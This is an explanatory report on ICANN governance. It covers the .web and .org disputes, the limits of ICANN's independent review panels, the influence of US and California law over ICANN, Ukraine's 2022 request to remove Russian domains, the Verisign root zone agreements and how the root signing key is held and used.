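Verisign can set its own prices for .web because its agreement with the US government, which limits .com prices, does not apply. Trademark holders can register names from 10 December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Verisign to open initial batch of .web registrations on 10 December*. Domain Brief's *.web ist ab dem 6. April 2027 frei registrierbar* gives 6 April 2027 as the date registration opens to everyone.

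The first panel ruled that the Board had to make a decision. The second could have tested whether that decision was fair and properly reasoned, but the settlement ended the case, and no independent body will now do so unless another claimant with standing appears. Altanovo owned the claim and could drop it for its own reasons. People who register domain names also had an interest in how ICANN treated a possible rival to .com, but they were not parties and could not keep the case going.

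### .africa and the price caps

Sophia Bekele, who wrote the article about remedies, has been through the process herself. Her company, DotConnectAfrica (DCA), applied for .africa. In 2015 it won a ruling that the Board had acted inconsistently with ICANN's articles and bylaws, but it did not get the domain.

DCA then went to court. Bekele explains in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (2026) that her lawyers had argued during the review that DCA had no other forum. The court held DCA to that position under judicial estoppel, which stops a party from winning on one argument and later relying on the opposite. Her evidence of alleged staff misconduct never went to trial. ICANN answered that DCA should have filed for another review.

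Bekele is a losing applicant with a grievance, and her more serious allegations about ICANN's staff remain unproven. Still, it is troubling that DCA had to treat the review as its only remedy in order to pursue it, and that this position later kept DCA out of court.

She lists other claimants who won their reviews but gained little. The company behind .inc, .llc and .llp won its review and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied its applications. She also includes .amazon, a dispute she regards as resolved only by politics, but Amazon did eventually obtain that domain.

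A case about prices shows the limits of a panel's authority more clearly. In 2019, ICANN removed the price caps from its contracts for .org and .info. Namecheap, which sells domain names, filed for review and won on procedural grounds. It also asked the panel to declare that the decision "must be annulled". The panel replied that this would amount to ordering ICANN to act, and that it "lacks authority to make such an order" (quoted in ICANN, 2024).

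When ICANN reconsidered, the responsible committee recommended keeping both contracts without price controls, the result that Namecheap had challenged (ICANN, 2024). Namecheap filed for a second review and asked a California court to make ICANN approach the two registries about some form of price control. The court refused, finding that ICANN had considered the panel's recommendations and that there was therefore "nothing for this Court to enforce" (Murphy, 2025). By then the price of .info had risen 75 per cent, from $10.84 to $19 a year, while the price of .org had not changed.

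The court's reasoning limits the value of the 2016 reforms. A claimant can go to court if ICANN rejects a ruling, but if the ruling only recommends that ICANN reconsider a decision, ICANN complies by reconsidering it, even if it reaches the same decision again.

### A finding, a new decision or the domain itself

Someone who challenges an official decision may want three different things, and ICANN's process treats them very differently.

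| What the claimant wants | What a panel can do | What happened with .web |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that ICANN broke its rules | Declare it, with binding force | The panel declared it in May 2021 |
| A new decision | Recommend a pause while the Board considers the ruling | The Board decided for NDC in April 2023 |
| The thing in dispute | Nothing directly | Verisign received it in July 2026 |

Claimants who can prove their case reliably get findings from an independent review, and these have some value. The .web ruling established facts that ICANN had kept from the other bidders, and it forced the Board to address a complaint it had avoided for years. Claimants are less certain to get a new decision, because the Board makes it and can take a long time, and no panel can award them the domain.

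The pause turned out to be the claimant's most powerful tool. Although the review procedure cannot award anything, it had a large effect because ICANN kept .web out of the root zone during both reviews and the talks before them. The delay gave Altanovo leverage, and if Verisign did pay for the settlement, Altanovo profited from that leverage whether or not its second complaint had any merit. The delay also affected other people, since nobody could register a .web name for ten years. Verisign had spent $135 million on a domain it couldn't use, but .com faced no competition from .web in the meantime.

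### Should arbitrators have more power?

Bekele argues that a ruling without a remedy is "just documentation". An applicant can spend millions of dollars and prove that ICANN broke its rules, only to be invited to start another procedure. "Process cannot become the remedy for the failure of process," she writes. Her criticism is strongest when the body that broke the rules also decides what to do about it. In the .web case, ICANN had spent three years defending its conduct against Afilias before its Board began to judge Afilias's complaint.

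ICANN and Verisign replied, with good reason, that arbitrators should not choose who runs a top-level domain. A panel hears a dispute between a claimant and ICANN, but its choice of operator would also affect other applicants and everyone who later registered a name. When the .web panel ruled, nobody had examined the allegation that Afilias had broken the auction rules too, so awarding it the domain could have rewarded one rule-breaker at the expense of another. An arbitrator who could order changes to the root would also become a new target for anyone who wanted to control the root.

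These are reasons not to let a panel pick the winner, but they don't explain why it cannot cancel a decision that broke the rules. Courts that review government agencies often set a decision aside and send it back to the agency, which still makes the new one. If the Namecheap panel had held this power, the price caps would not have returned automatically as the panel's own policy, but ICANN would have had to justify removing them through a proper process before relying on the decision.

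A panel could also set a deadline, or require people who had not handled the original complaint to make the new decision. Either power would have helped with .web, where the Board took sixteen months to answer a question that had been pending since 2016, without letting the arbitrators choose an operator. A power to cancel decisions would not have helped Afilias much by itself, because ICANN's main breach was failing to make a decision.

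## The blocked sale of .org and the role of California law

The price caps that Namecheap tried to restore had covered .org, which many charities and other nonprofits use. ICANN removed the caps in 2019, and later that year the owner of the .org registry agreed to sell it to a private equity firm. ICANN refused to approve the sale in April 2020, fifteen days after California's attorney general urged it to do so. He could intervene because ICANN is a California corporation. Other governments had long objected to ICANN's dependence on American law.

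### The registry and its price caps

In 2002, ICANN held a competition for a new operator of .org and chose the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet's development. The society set up Public Interest Registry (PIR), a Pennsylvania nonprofit, to run .org. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), PIR earned nearly $95 million in 2018 and passed more than $48 million of it to the Internet Society.

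PIR's old contract let it raise prices by up to 10 per cent a year, as Murphy (2025) explained in *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*. ICANN dropped the limit when it renewed the contract. In *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra (2020), counted more than 3,000 comments against the change and six in favour.

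The panel in Namecheap's first case ruled in December 2022 that ICANN had not been transparent enough and that the Board should have made the decision itself, according to Domain Name Wire's *ICANN on Namecheap decision it was a mixed bag* (2023). Murphy (2026) reported in *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* that Namecheap dropped its second case in November 2025 but kept the right to file again. PIR kept its prices unchanged, but nobody could have known in late 2019 that it would, and a buyer might have changed them.

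### The sale to Ethos Capital

On 13 November 2019, PIR announced that the Internet Society would sell it to Ethos Capital, a new investment firm. Digital Watch's *The .org controversy* gives the price as $1.135 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company, and the Internet Society would use the proceeds as an endowment. Rosenzweig noticed "a faint odor of insider dealing" because the buyers included a former chief executive of ICANN, but added that nobody had clearly provable evidence of a conflict of interest.

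The deal depended on a $360 million loan (Becerra's letter put it at $300 million). The loan would help the buyers pay for PIR, but PIR would have to repay it from .org's income. PIR would also start paying tax, and its new investors would expect a return. PIR would no longer have to support the Internet Society, which at the 2018 rate would save it about $240 million over five years. Becerra wrote that the loan was due in five years, so this saving would not have covered it even before interest and tax. PIR would have needed more income, lower costs or a new loan.

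Opponents feared higher prices and worse service. In a letter, 824 nonprofits, including the Girl Scouts, objected to the sale, as did state charity officials and members of Congress. Protesters took a petition to ICANN's Los Angeles offices in January 2020. ICANN's user committee, ALAC, also criticised the deal.

Ethos and PIR responded by offering to write commitments into PIR's contract with ICANN. They would limit price increases until June 2027 and create a Stewardship Council with a veto over changes to PIR's policies on censorship and the use of personal data. They also promised a fund for .org users and an annual report.

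### Becerra's letter and the Board's refusal

PIR's contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, and ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. ICANN sent PIR three rounds of questions, and the two agreed five times to extend the deadline.

ICANN (2020) acknowledged that it was subject to regulation by the California attorney general, who supervises the state's charitable organisations. His office can investigate whether a nonprofit is following its articles of incorporation, and can go to court if it is not. On 23 January 2020, ICANN received a subpoena from the office about the sale.

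Becerra's letter followed on 15 April. He began with ICANN's articles, which commit it to "promoting the global public interest in the operational stability of the Internet". He argued that ICANN had chosen PIR in 2002 because it was a nonprofit that would answer to noncommercial users, and that this would no longer be true after the sale. Ethos had not identified the new services meant to pay for the loan. If the plans failed, PIR might cut operations on which the Red Cross, the World Health Organization and others relied. He also objected that the contract favoured automatic renewal, which would make an inexperienced operator hard to replace.

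ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval", Becerra wrote. He ended by promising "whatever action necessary to protect Californians and the nonprofit community".

The Board refused consent on 30 April. It left PIR free to apply again if a Pennsylvania court approved the conversion to a for-profit company, but the Internet Society said PIR was no longer for sale. The society complained that ICANN had "acted as a regulatory body it was never meant to be".

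### What stopped the sale

Rosenzweig credits the attorney general with stopping the sale. He thinks the public opposition would probably have failed without the attorney general, and that it helped mainly by making the sale politically important enough for him to act.

The timing partly supports this view. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's attorney general problem* (2020) reported that the Board had planned to decide on the sale at a special meeting on 17 April, three days before its deadline. When the letter arrived, ICANN dropped the item from the agenda and agreed with PIR to extend the deadline to 4 May. The letter therefore delayed the decision, but how the directors would have voted on 17 April is unknown.

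In its resolution, the Board called the letter "one aspect of support" for refusing and said that the letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome". Many of its other reasons match Becerra's: the debt, the loss of nonprofit status, Ethos's inexperience, the secrecy about investors, and the lack of any evidence that PIR needed new owners to offer new services. The overlap doesn't prove the Board borrowed its reasons from him. ICANN had been asking PIR about its finances and its future owners since December, and Becerra relied partly on the gaps in PIR's answers.

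The directors also had objections that do not appear in his letter. PIR's board would approve the members of the Stewardship Council, so the new owners might come to control the body meant to restrain them. ICANN would have to enforce promises that PIR had previously kept through its own nonprofit structure. Investors might take cash out of PIR or press Ethos to sell early. Pennsylvania's authorities had not yet ruled on the conversion. These specific objections suggest that the Board would have had grounds to refuse without pressure from California.

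But the resolution also contains evidence of that pressure. The Board cited Becerra's continuing investigation and his promise of further action in support of its refusal, though it conceded that he might not have seen PIR's latest information. It added that refusing would help "maintain the stability and viability of ICANN as an entity". A court fight with its own regulator might have threatened ICANN's survival, which the sale of a registry would not normally do.

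Refusing carried a legal risk too, because Ethos could sue ICANN for withholding consent unreasonably. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that ICANN might have weighed a court battle with Ethos against one with Becerra. Becerra's letter made approval riskier and gave ICANN an argument that refusal was reasonable. Most likely, the directors had serious doubts about the sale and the letter made it much safer to act on them.

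The Empowered Community took no formal part in blocking the sale. Its power over asset sales covers only ICANN's own assets, not the sale of a registry company. It could have requested reconsideration or independent review but did not. According to ICANN's *Consideration of BAMC's Recommendation on Reconsideration Request 20-1*, a registrar filed a reconsideration request, which the Board dismissed as moot after refusing the sale. In its published reasons, the Board discussed the attorney general at length and did not mention the Empowered Community. This gives little support to Drazek and colleagues' view that the possibility of a community challenge influenced the Board.

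### The .com price increase

A month before it blocked the sale, ICANN approved a contract amendment that let Verisign raise .com prices, even though the amendment had drawn far more objections than the sale. The wholesale price of a .com name had been frozen at $7.85 a year since 2012.

Weinstein (2020), in *Staff Report of Public Comment Proceeding*, found that 95 per cent of the 9,043 public comments dealt with the price and that these were "nearly unanimous" in opposing the increase or voicing concern. Only about 20 of them were neutral or favourable. Rosenzweig reported that more than 98 per cent of all comments expressed opposition, which is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent figure unless some people objected to other parts of the deal.

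Fewer people had thought about the question independently than submitted comments. A trade group for domain investors, who buy names to resell them, provided a tool for generating comments, and several registrars gave their customers templates. More than 1,000 domain owners used the standard wording or a variation of it. Among those who made their own arguments, people in poorer countries wrote that exchange rates already made .com names expensive, and GoDaddy, the largest registrar, asked for an independent economic study before prices rose.

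ICANN's chief executive approved the amendment the day after Weinstein's report. He wrote that ICANN "is not a competition authority or price regulator" and had long left .com prices to the US government (ICANN, 2020). Verisign also agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for work on DNS security. Some commenters called this money a payoff, which ICANN's staff denied.

ICANN and Verisign had announced that the .com price could reach $10.26 by October 2026. It did, and then rose to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, according to Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026). The new price is 40 per cent higher than the frozen price.

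No outside authority tried to stop the increase, and the US Commerce Department and ICANN could each treat it as the other's responsibility. Commerce, which imposed the freeze in 2012, agreed in 2018 that Verisign and ICANN could lift it. ICANN had also promised Verisign in 2016 that it would negotiate in good faith to bring the .com contract into line with such changes. The domain investors' group replied that Commerce had allowed an increase but not required one, and that ICANN could have agreed to a smaller increase or none. Rosenzweig adds that the US government had publicly expected ICANN to protect the public's interest in .com prices.

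In both cases, ICANN's decision matched the position of a government with legal authority over one of the parties. ICANN refused the .org sale, which California opposed, and approved the .com price increase, which the US government had already allowed. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and these differed in other ways. ALAC, for example, criticised the .org sale but welcomed the anti-abuse measures in the .com deal "with happy hearts". Still, the cases suggest that public comments had more influence when an official who could take ICANN to court agreed with them.

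### Why ICANN stayed in California

ICANN began in California largely because Jon Postel worked there. CircleID's *Effects of ICANN's Legal Presence in the US Under California Legislation* explains that the nonprofit public benefit corporation was the form available under state law for an organisation like ICANN. Such a corporation has no owners and must serve the purposes in its articles, so the attorney general can supervise it.

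ICANN's *Multiple Layers of Jurisdiction* explains that the bylaws adopted for the 2016 transition require ICANN's headquarters to be in Los Angeles County, and PTI and the Empowered Community to be California organisations. A 2016 CircleID article observed that the reforms tied ICANN more closely to the state's nonprofit law while postponing the argument over whether it should stay in California. The Empowered Community's role as designator comes from California law, so moving ICANN abroad would have meant rebuilding that arrangement under different law.

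California law had already helped one critic on ICANN's board. While Karl Auerbach was an elected director, he had to sue ICANN to see its financial records. In a comment on CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root* (2025), he recalls that the case took eighteen months and that he won because state law gave directors a clear right to inspect records.

Auerbach, a California lawyer, doubts that the Empowered Community has an equally firm legal basis for its powers, which have not yet been seriously tested. He argues that state law makes directors ultimately responsible for a corporation and that it is unclear how far an outside body can overturn their decisions. John Curran, the president of the North American address registry, replied that lawyers had reviewed the arrangement during the transition and that ICANN's directors accept the community's powers as enforceable.

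### Brazil's objection and the jurisdiction group

Brazil led the governments that objected to US jurisdiction over ICANN. In a dissent dated 24 October 2017, Brazil (2017) complained that American legislators, courts, enforcement agencies and regulators could interfere with work ICANN did for the whole world. It argued that ICANN could not be accountable to all its stakeholders while one country's authorities had this power.

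The dissent concerned a draft report from the jurisdiction working group, which was part of Work Stream 2, the reforms left until after the transition. The group had a narrow mandate. *CCWG-Accountability WS2 Jurisdiction Subgroup Recommendations* (2017) quotes the group's instructions to focus on "the settlement of dispute jurisdiction issues". Rosenzweig, who took part, recalls that members spent much of their time on practical questions, such as how ICANN could deal with registrars in countries under US sanctions.

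He also writes that Brazil and its allies wanted ICANN to be completely immune from American law or to move its legal headquarters abroad. Brazil described a more limited aim at ICANN's meeting that autumn. According to Digital Watch's *Jurisdiction issues in focus at ICANN60*, Brazil accepted that ICANN would stay in the United States and wanted to keep exploring partial immunity. It did not oppose the draft recommendations but considered them incomplete.

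A participant replied on an ICANN mailing list that the dissenters were disputing the group's consensus only because their own, much broader position could never win consensus. This was a fair description of the politics, but it did not address Brazil's complaint, because a group told to concentrate on settling disputes was unlikely to resolve whether American authorities should have power over ICANN at all.

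The group finished its work in June 2018. ICANN's *Final Report* (2018), dated 24 June, included the group's recommendations on the narrower questions, with the minority's statement and a transcript of the autumn debate as annexes. ICANN remained fully subject to American law.

### One state's view of the global public interest

Less than two years later, Becerra used the kind of power that Brazil had objected to. Rosenzweig concludes that the critics were right that American law would continue to influence ICANN, but wrong to expect harm. He thinks most people with a stake in .org would consider the result benign.

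The attorney general can hold ICANN to the purposes in its articles of incorporation, but he has no general right to regulate the internet. Those purposes include "the global public interest", a phrase broad enough to cover many decisions, and Becerra used it to judge a buyer's finances and experience. He answered to California's voters. A charity in Brazil that used .org had the same interest in the sale, but no official of its own had comparable power over ICANN. It benefited because Becerra happened to share its concerns.

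CircleID's *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (2020) reports that Jonathan Zuck, who later led ALAC's petitions, advised that it is "never a good idea" to antagonise a state attorney general, but also warned that giving in would set "a bad precedent". The article supports that warning, arguing that other governments might learn from the episode that they could pressure ICANN to censor the internet.

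Rosenzweig objects that nobody can rely on such help. That help depended on a large public campaign, a sympathetic official and other governments' failure to free ICANN from American law. A different attorney general might have ignored the .org sale, or used the same authority for a purpose that most of ICANN's community opposed.

Full immunity would have removed this danger along with the attorney general's power to intervene. It could also have stopped Namecheap from asking a California court to confirm its arbitration ruling, and the Empowered Community from suing ICANN's Board. Partial immunity might have preserved those rights, but somebody would have had to decide which American laws still applied. If Brazil's objection to "regulatory bodies" had covered the supervision of charities, the Board would have decided the future of .org without having to consider Becerra's threat.

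## Ukraine's request to remove Russian domains, and the powers states still hold

Two years after the .org decision, ICANN received a more drastic request. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's country domains from the root zone. ICANN refused within days. Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, but American courts and agencies still have several ways to put pressure on ICANN and Verisign.

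### What Ukraine asked for

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, wrote to Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive. Fedorov (2022) argued that Russian websites spread the propaganda that had made the invasion's crimes possible, and that Russian attacks on Ukrainian computer systems were stopping citizens and officials from communicating. He asked ICANN to do three things:

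- Revoke the domains .ru, .рф (Russia's domain in Cyrillic) and .su (the old Soviet domain, which Russians still manage), either permanently or temporarily. He added that the list might grow.
- Help revoke the SSL certificates of websites in those domains. Browsers use these certificates to check that they have reached the right site over an encrypted connection.
- Shut down root servers in St Petersburg and Moscow.

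Fedorov also planned to write to RIPE NCC, the regional registry that allocates internet addresses to Russian networks. He wanted it to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members and block the root servers it operated. He thought these measures would push users towards reliable information in other domains.

### ICANN's reasons for refusing

Marby argued on policy grounds that ICANN had to stay neutral. He wrote that its mission did not extend to punishing or sanctioning part of the internet "regardless of the provocations", as Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* reported. In response to Fedorov's point about propaganda, he argued that people can get reliable information and a range of viewpoints only with broad access to the internet, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*.

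Marby also said ICANN lacked the authority. For country domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties in that country. The agreed policies did not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative or at another country's request. In the passages internetnews.me quoted, he added that other companies issue certificates and that independent operators maintain the root servers.

His answer about the root servers was incomplete, because every server on Fedorov's list had the address of a root server that ICANN itself runs. David Conrad, a DNS engineer, wrote on a network operators' mailing list that ICANN "could conceivably" switch them off "unilaterally" (Conrad, 2022). ICANN had the authority to do so, and its refusal was a matter of policy.

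Marby predicted that the measures would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. He said little about whether they would work, but engineers discussed this at length. Conrad pointed out that if every operator closed its root servers in Russia, Russian resolvers would query servers abroad and lookups would take slightly longer. Cutting Russia off from the root would also require someone to block that traffic at its borders. Even then, he thought Russia probably had substitutes ready, since it had been practising running its networks in isolation. Daniel (2022) added that some root servers let anyone copy the whole root zone, so an operator can set up a local root server anywhere.

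| Request | Could ICANN have done it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove .ru, .рф and .su | Technically yes, but no policy allowed it | Names in those domains fail for anyone who follows the official root |
| Help revoke certificates | No, because other companies issue them | Browsers warn visitors or refuse to connect |
| Shut down root servers in Russia | Yes for its own servers, no for other operators' | Lookups take slightly longer |

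RIPE NCC took the same position as ICANN, stating that wars and political disputes should not affect the means to communicate. Andrew Sullivan, who led the Internet Society, wrote that disconnecting another country from the internet was as wrong as a government disconnecting its own.

Some people and companies involved in the DNS preferred narrower measures. GoDaddy, Namecheap and other registrars restricted their business with Russia (Murphy, 2022, *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains*). In March, 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, backed a block-list of sanctioned domain names and addresses. Such a list could single out a propaganda site, whereas a change to the root would affect every school, shop and opposition newspaper that used .ru.

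### What would happen if .ru disappeared

To delete .ru, PTI would send the change to Verisign. Under ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016), Verisign may run technical checks and report any problem, but must process the change if ICANN then confirms it.

The root servers would then publish a file without .ru. Resolvers would keep using their stored records for up to about two days. After that they would query the root again and receive the answer that .ru did not exist, and websites and email addresses ending in .ru would stop working for the resolvers' users. The computers behind those names would keep running, and the Russian registry would still have its database and name servers, but the official root would no longer direct anyone to them.

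An operator could get around this by configuring a resolver with the addresses of the old .ru servers. If the resolver checked DNSSEC signatures, the operator would also have to make an exception for .ru, because the signed root would confirm that the domain did not exist. A government could impose this workaround on a whole country. The federal appeals court in Washington explained in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Henderson, 2016) that a state can order the internet providers on its territory to use its own version of the DNS.

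Russia would have had good reason to do this. People in Russia, the main audience for the propaganda Fedorov wanted to stop, might then have lost access to .ru only briefly, while people abroad lost it for much longer. Russian providers would also have been using a state-controlled directory, in which the government could change the entries for foreign domains too.

The .su domain is a slightly different case, because the Soviet Union no longer exists. Domain Incite noted that Marby's letter would not stop ICANN from retiring .su once ICANN had approved the proper policies. ICANN could apply a general rule for the codes of former countries without judging anyone's conduct in a war.

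### The attempt to seize Iran's domain

American courts had already considered whether someone could take a country's domain against its will. Victims of terrorist attacks and their families held seven unpaid judgments, totaling about $1.8 billion, against Iran, Syria and North Korea. In June 2014, they served legal papers on ICANN to seize .ir, .sy and .kp, along with the countries' internet addresses. They planned to sell or license the right to run the domains.

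A district court ruled against them that November. It held that a country domain cannot exist apart from the services that keep it working, so creditors could not seize it under local law. On 2 August 2016, the appeals court upheld the result for a different reason. Henderson assumed, without deciding, that the domains were property and that the three governments had some ownership interest in them. She relied on a clause in the law on terrorism judgments that lets a court protect parties who are not liable for the debt, in this case ICANN and others.

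She thought a forced transfer would harm them in several ways. It would bypass ICANN's checks on whether a new manager was competent and committed to serving local users. The existing managers would not hand over their records, and the court could not compel them to because their servers were abroad. The root would then direct queries for .ir to a new operator that did not know where the existing .ir websites were. Other countries might also react by abandoning ICANN's root and setting up another, a "doomsday scenario" that Henderson wrote was "not beyond imagining".

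The ruling makes it hard for private creditors to seize a country's domain, but it doesn't put the root beyond the reach of American courts. Henderson left open whether a country domain is property, and she relied on a clause that might not apply to an order under another law. The US government also supported ICANN, telling the court that the DNS should be "free from the control of any government, including our own". A court might find the same question harder if the government itself asked for the change.

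Courts elsewhere can act on names below the root. Dawson (2026) complained to ICANN about a December 2025 trademark ruling by the Delhi High Court. The ruling appears to require registrars to disclose customers' details within 72 hours, permanently block infringing names and refuse certain new registrations. Such an order puts pressure on companies that do business in India and requires no change to the root zone.

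### Sanctions law and the agreements with Verisign

ICANN and Verisign are American corporations, so they must comply with US sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions and can license work they would otherwise forbid. The root zone agreement requires ICANN to seek, for itself and Verisign, the kinds of licence that OFAC had previously granted them jointly for managing the root zone.

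Maintaining a sanctioned country's domain may therefore depend on American permission. If OFAC withheld a licence, the entry would more likely go without updates than be removed. The domain's manager might be unable to replace a failed name server, for example, and the domain would become less reliable over time.

Another clause lets Verisign suspend any part of its service to comply with the law, without breaching its contract. It may delay, delete, freeze or transfer the root zone file, but only as far as the law requires, and it must notify ICANN if it legally can. The clause gives the US government no new power, since an agency or court would still need a legal basis for its order. But it means such an order could change the root through Verisign even if ICANN objected.

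ICANN and Verisign signed the agreement on 28 September 2016, and Verisign announced that it had been renewed for another eight years from 20 October 2024. ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024), dated the same day, added a category of urgent changes for domains with minor operational problems and required both parties to test their continuity plans at least every other year. It did not change the clauses on suspension and sanctions licences.

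Verisign also has a Cooperative Agreement with the Commerce Department. It now mostly concerns .com and no longer covers root zone maintenance. The department had to release Verisign from that duty before the new agreement with ICANN could take effect. According to ICANN (2024), the Cooperative Agreement renews automatically every six years unless the department gives notice at least 120 days before the term ends. NTIA's *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) explained the latest renewal the day before it happened.

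| Agreement | Parties | Current term |
|---|---|---|
| Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement | ICANN and Verisign | October 2024 to October 2032 |
| Cooperative Agreement | US Commerce Department and Verisign | November 2024 to November 2030 |
| .com Registry Agreement | ICANN and Verisign | November 2024 to November 2030 |

The government's leverage over .com is limited too. Murphy (2024) reports in *Verisign has much to be thankful for as .com contract renewed* that the government admitted it could not take back Verisign's right to raise prices.

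Replacing Verisign as root zone maintainer would be much simpler than replacing PTI. Since the fifth anniversary of Verisign's agreement with ICANN, either party has been able to start the replacement process without giving a reason. ICANN must then convene a committee to write a tender, consult the public and review the bids. If nobody suitable bids, ICANN tries to do the work itself temporarily. Verisign can stop work a year after the process begins. According to ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* (2016), the community can also require a change of provider through a consensus process.

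ICANN could start an emergency takeover if Verisign suspended its service to comply with the law and this caused serious disruption for more than seven days. It could do the same if a cyberattack, natural disaster or similar event stopped the service for that long. A takeover would be much less useful after an American legal order than after a cyberattack, because the same authorities could usually direct the order at ICANN too.

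### How much protection the transition gave

The exchange with Ukraine is good evidence that ICANN will keep to its rules when a foreign government with a sympathetic cause asks it to break them. Refusing was unpopular outside the DNS world, and Domain Incite expected ICANN to lose some goodwill. ICANN also declined to close root servers it had the power to close on its own, and its decision protected the domains of a country at odds with the United States.

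ICANN's refusal is much weaker evidence that the transition made the difference. NTIA never refused a root zone change while it had the power to, so Ukraine might have received the same answer under the old system. The transition did change who had to answer. Before October 2016, Ukraine could have lobbied the White House to approve the removal, and Russia could have blamed Washington whatever happened. By 2022, root zone changes no longer needed routine approval from a US agency.

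Conrad predicted that Ukraine's request would fail, but he made an exception for a court or executive order in ICANN's own jurisdiction, which Ukraine did not have. In the .org case, ICANN reached the result that California's attorney general wanted after he threatened action. Its refusal of Ukraine's request is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a lawful demand from an American authority.

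The exchange also didn't test the new accountability mechanisms, because ICANN's management gave the answer the community wanted. The Empowered Community has no listed power to reject a root zone change. If Marby had agreed to remove .ru, network operators might have been the first to resist effectively, by restoring the domain on their own resolvers.

### Calls to reverse the transition

In June 2018, during President Trump's first term, NTIA asked the public whether it should "unwind" the transition, and if so how. The question was part of a wider inquiry into its international internet policy. NTIA did not reverse the transition.

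In March 2026, Michael Palage, an intellectual property lawyer with more than 25 years' involvement in ICANN, raised the idea again in *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, an opinion article on CircleID. ICANN's Board was considering a plan for a council that could revoke an organisation's status as a root server operator. NASA, the Defense Department and the Army's research laboratory each run one of the thirteen root servers. Palage argued that the Trump administration would not let a committee under a California corporation take them away, and that trying might provoke an executive order to reclaim the IANA functions.

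He also doubted that the administration would accept a proposed rule barring root server operators from publishing an altered root zone if it wanted to publish one during a military operation. This is speculation, but an agency that runs a root server could try to send altered records to its users. Resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures would reject them.

Palage's main evidence about the administration's thinking was a 2016 statement by Stephen Miller, a Trump adviser, urging Congress to stop the transition. That is weak evidence of policy ten years later. Palage also mentioned that ICANN had recently described its work with NTIA as constructive collaboration. This account is at least current, though it comes from ICANN.

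Milton Mueller replied in the comments that root servers are global infrastructure and that the three American ones are "legacy arrangements". He said the military's servers are among the worst performers. He thought Palage's talk of national infrastructure would encourage China, India and Russia, which he believes want root servers of their own.

Palage expected a confrontation as early as ICANN's meeting in Mumbai that month. In July, the Empowered Community was still approving bylaw amendments, and Verisign was still maintaining the root zone under its agreement with ICANN. An executive order alone could not revive NTIA's contract, which expired in 2016, because ICANN would have to sign it again. The order would need another legal basis, such as a sanctions or emergency power over American companies. If the order was lawful, Verisign's suspension clause would let the company comply.

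### The UN review and the governments that want a larger role

Other governments want to move control from ICANN to an intergovernmental body. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a member of ICANN's Board from 2013 to 2015, describes their campaign in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*. Some members of the UN's ITU have sought government control of domain names and internet addresses since 1998. They failed at the World Summit on the Information Society in 2005, and again in the 2010s when they tried to use the summit's promise of "enhanced cooperation" between governments.

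The UN's twenty-year review of the summit, known as WSIS+20, ended in December 2025. By Kleinwächter's account, it made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum is a UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy, and it has no authority over the root. Some states tried to add a separate track for governments, which Kleinwächter saw as another route to government control, but they failed. Member states also "took note" of guidelines for multistakeholder decision-making, wording that commits them to very little.

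The review therefore left ICANN in charge of the root but did not settle the argument. In September 2025, Russia had proposed that the ITU ask all its members whether a private corporation should manage critical internet resources. The working group did not adopt the questionnaire, although some members supported it. Russia then complained of "the imperfection of the Internet governance system" in a paper for the group's January 2026 meeting. Kleinwächter thought the dispute might resume at the ITU's main conference in Qatar in November 2026.

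Governments are also seeking more influence over internet addresses. Smart Africa, an intergovernmental alliance, backed a proposal for a Council of African Internet Governance while AFRINIC, Africa's regional address registry, was in difficulty. Critics feared that governments would take over address allocation. ICANN replied that it was unclear whether the plan met the rules for regional registries.

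The Russian government's position on ICANN differs from that of the country's domain registry. In 2022, the registry's website, cctld.ru, quoted Marby's refusal of Ukraine's request in order to reassure users that .ru would keep working. ICANN's neutrality had kept Russia's domains in the root, but three years later the government was still questioning whether a private corporation should be in charge of the root.

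## How the root signing key is held, used and replaced

PTI manages the root key under its naming contract with ICANN, but nobody at PTI can use the key alone. At least three people from outside ICANN must travel to a guarded site in the United States to help switch on the device that holds it, and they work on camera. ICANN has replaced the key twice, in October 2018 and October 2026, both times later than planned.

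### From the root key to one address

Suppose a resolver that checks signatures receives an address for example.org. It starts from its stored copy of the public root key and works downwards:

1. The root key signs the root zone's key set, a list of the public keys now valid for the root. The list includes Verisign's zone signing key.
2. Verisign's key signs the rest of the root zone. One of the signed records contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the key signing key for .org.
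3. The resolver fetches the key set for .org and checks that the key matching this fingerprint has signed it.
4. A key in that set signs the fingerprint of example.org's key.
5. A key belonging to example.org signs the address.

If any step fails, the resolver returns an error instead of the address. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, distributed faulty signatures during a routine key change. Resolvers that checked them could not verify answers for .de, and many German sites were hard to reach for about three hours.

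IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), which governs the root key, allows PTI to use it only to sign the root's key set and to prove that it holds the key. Every later signature depends on the key set's signature, so someone who stole the root key could approve a false zone signing key and use it to forge the whole root zone. The thief would still have to get the forged zone to resolvers, for example by intercepting their traffic.

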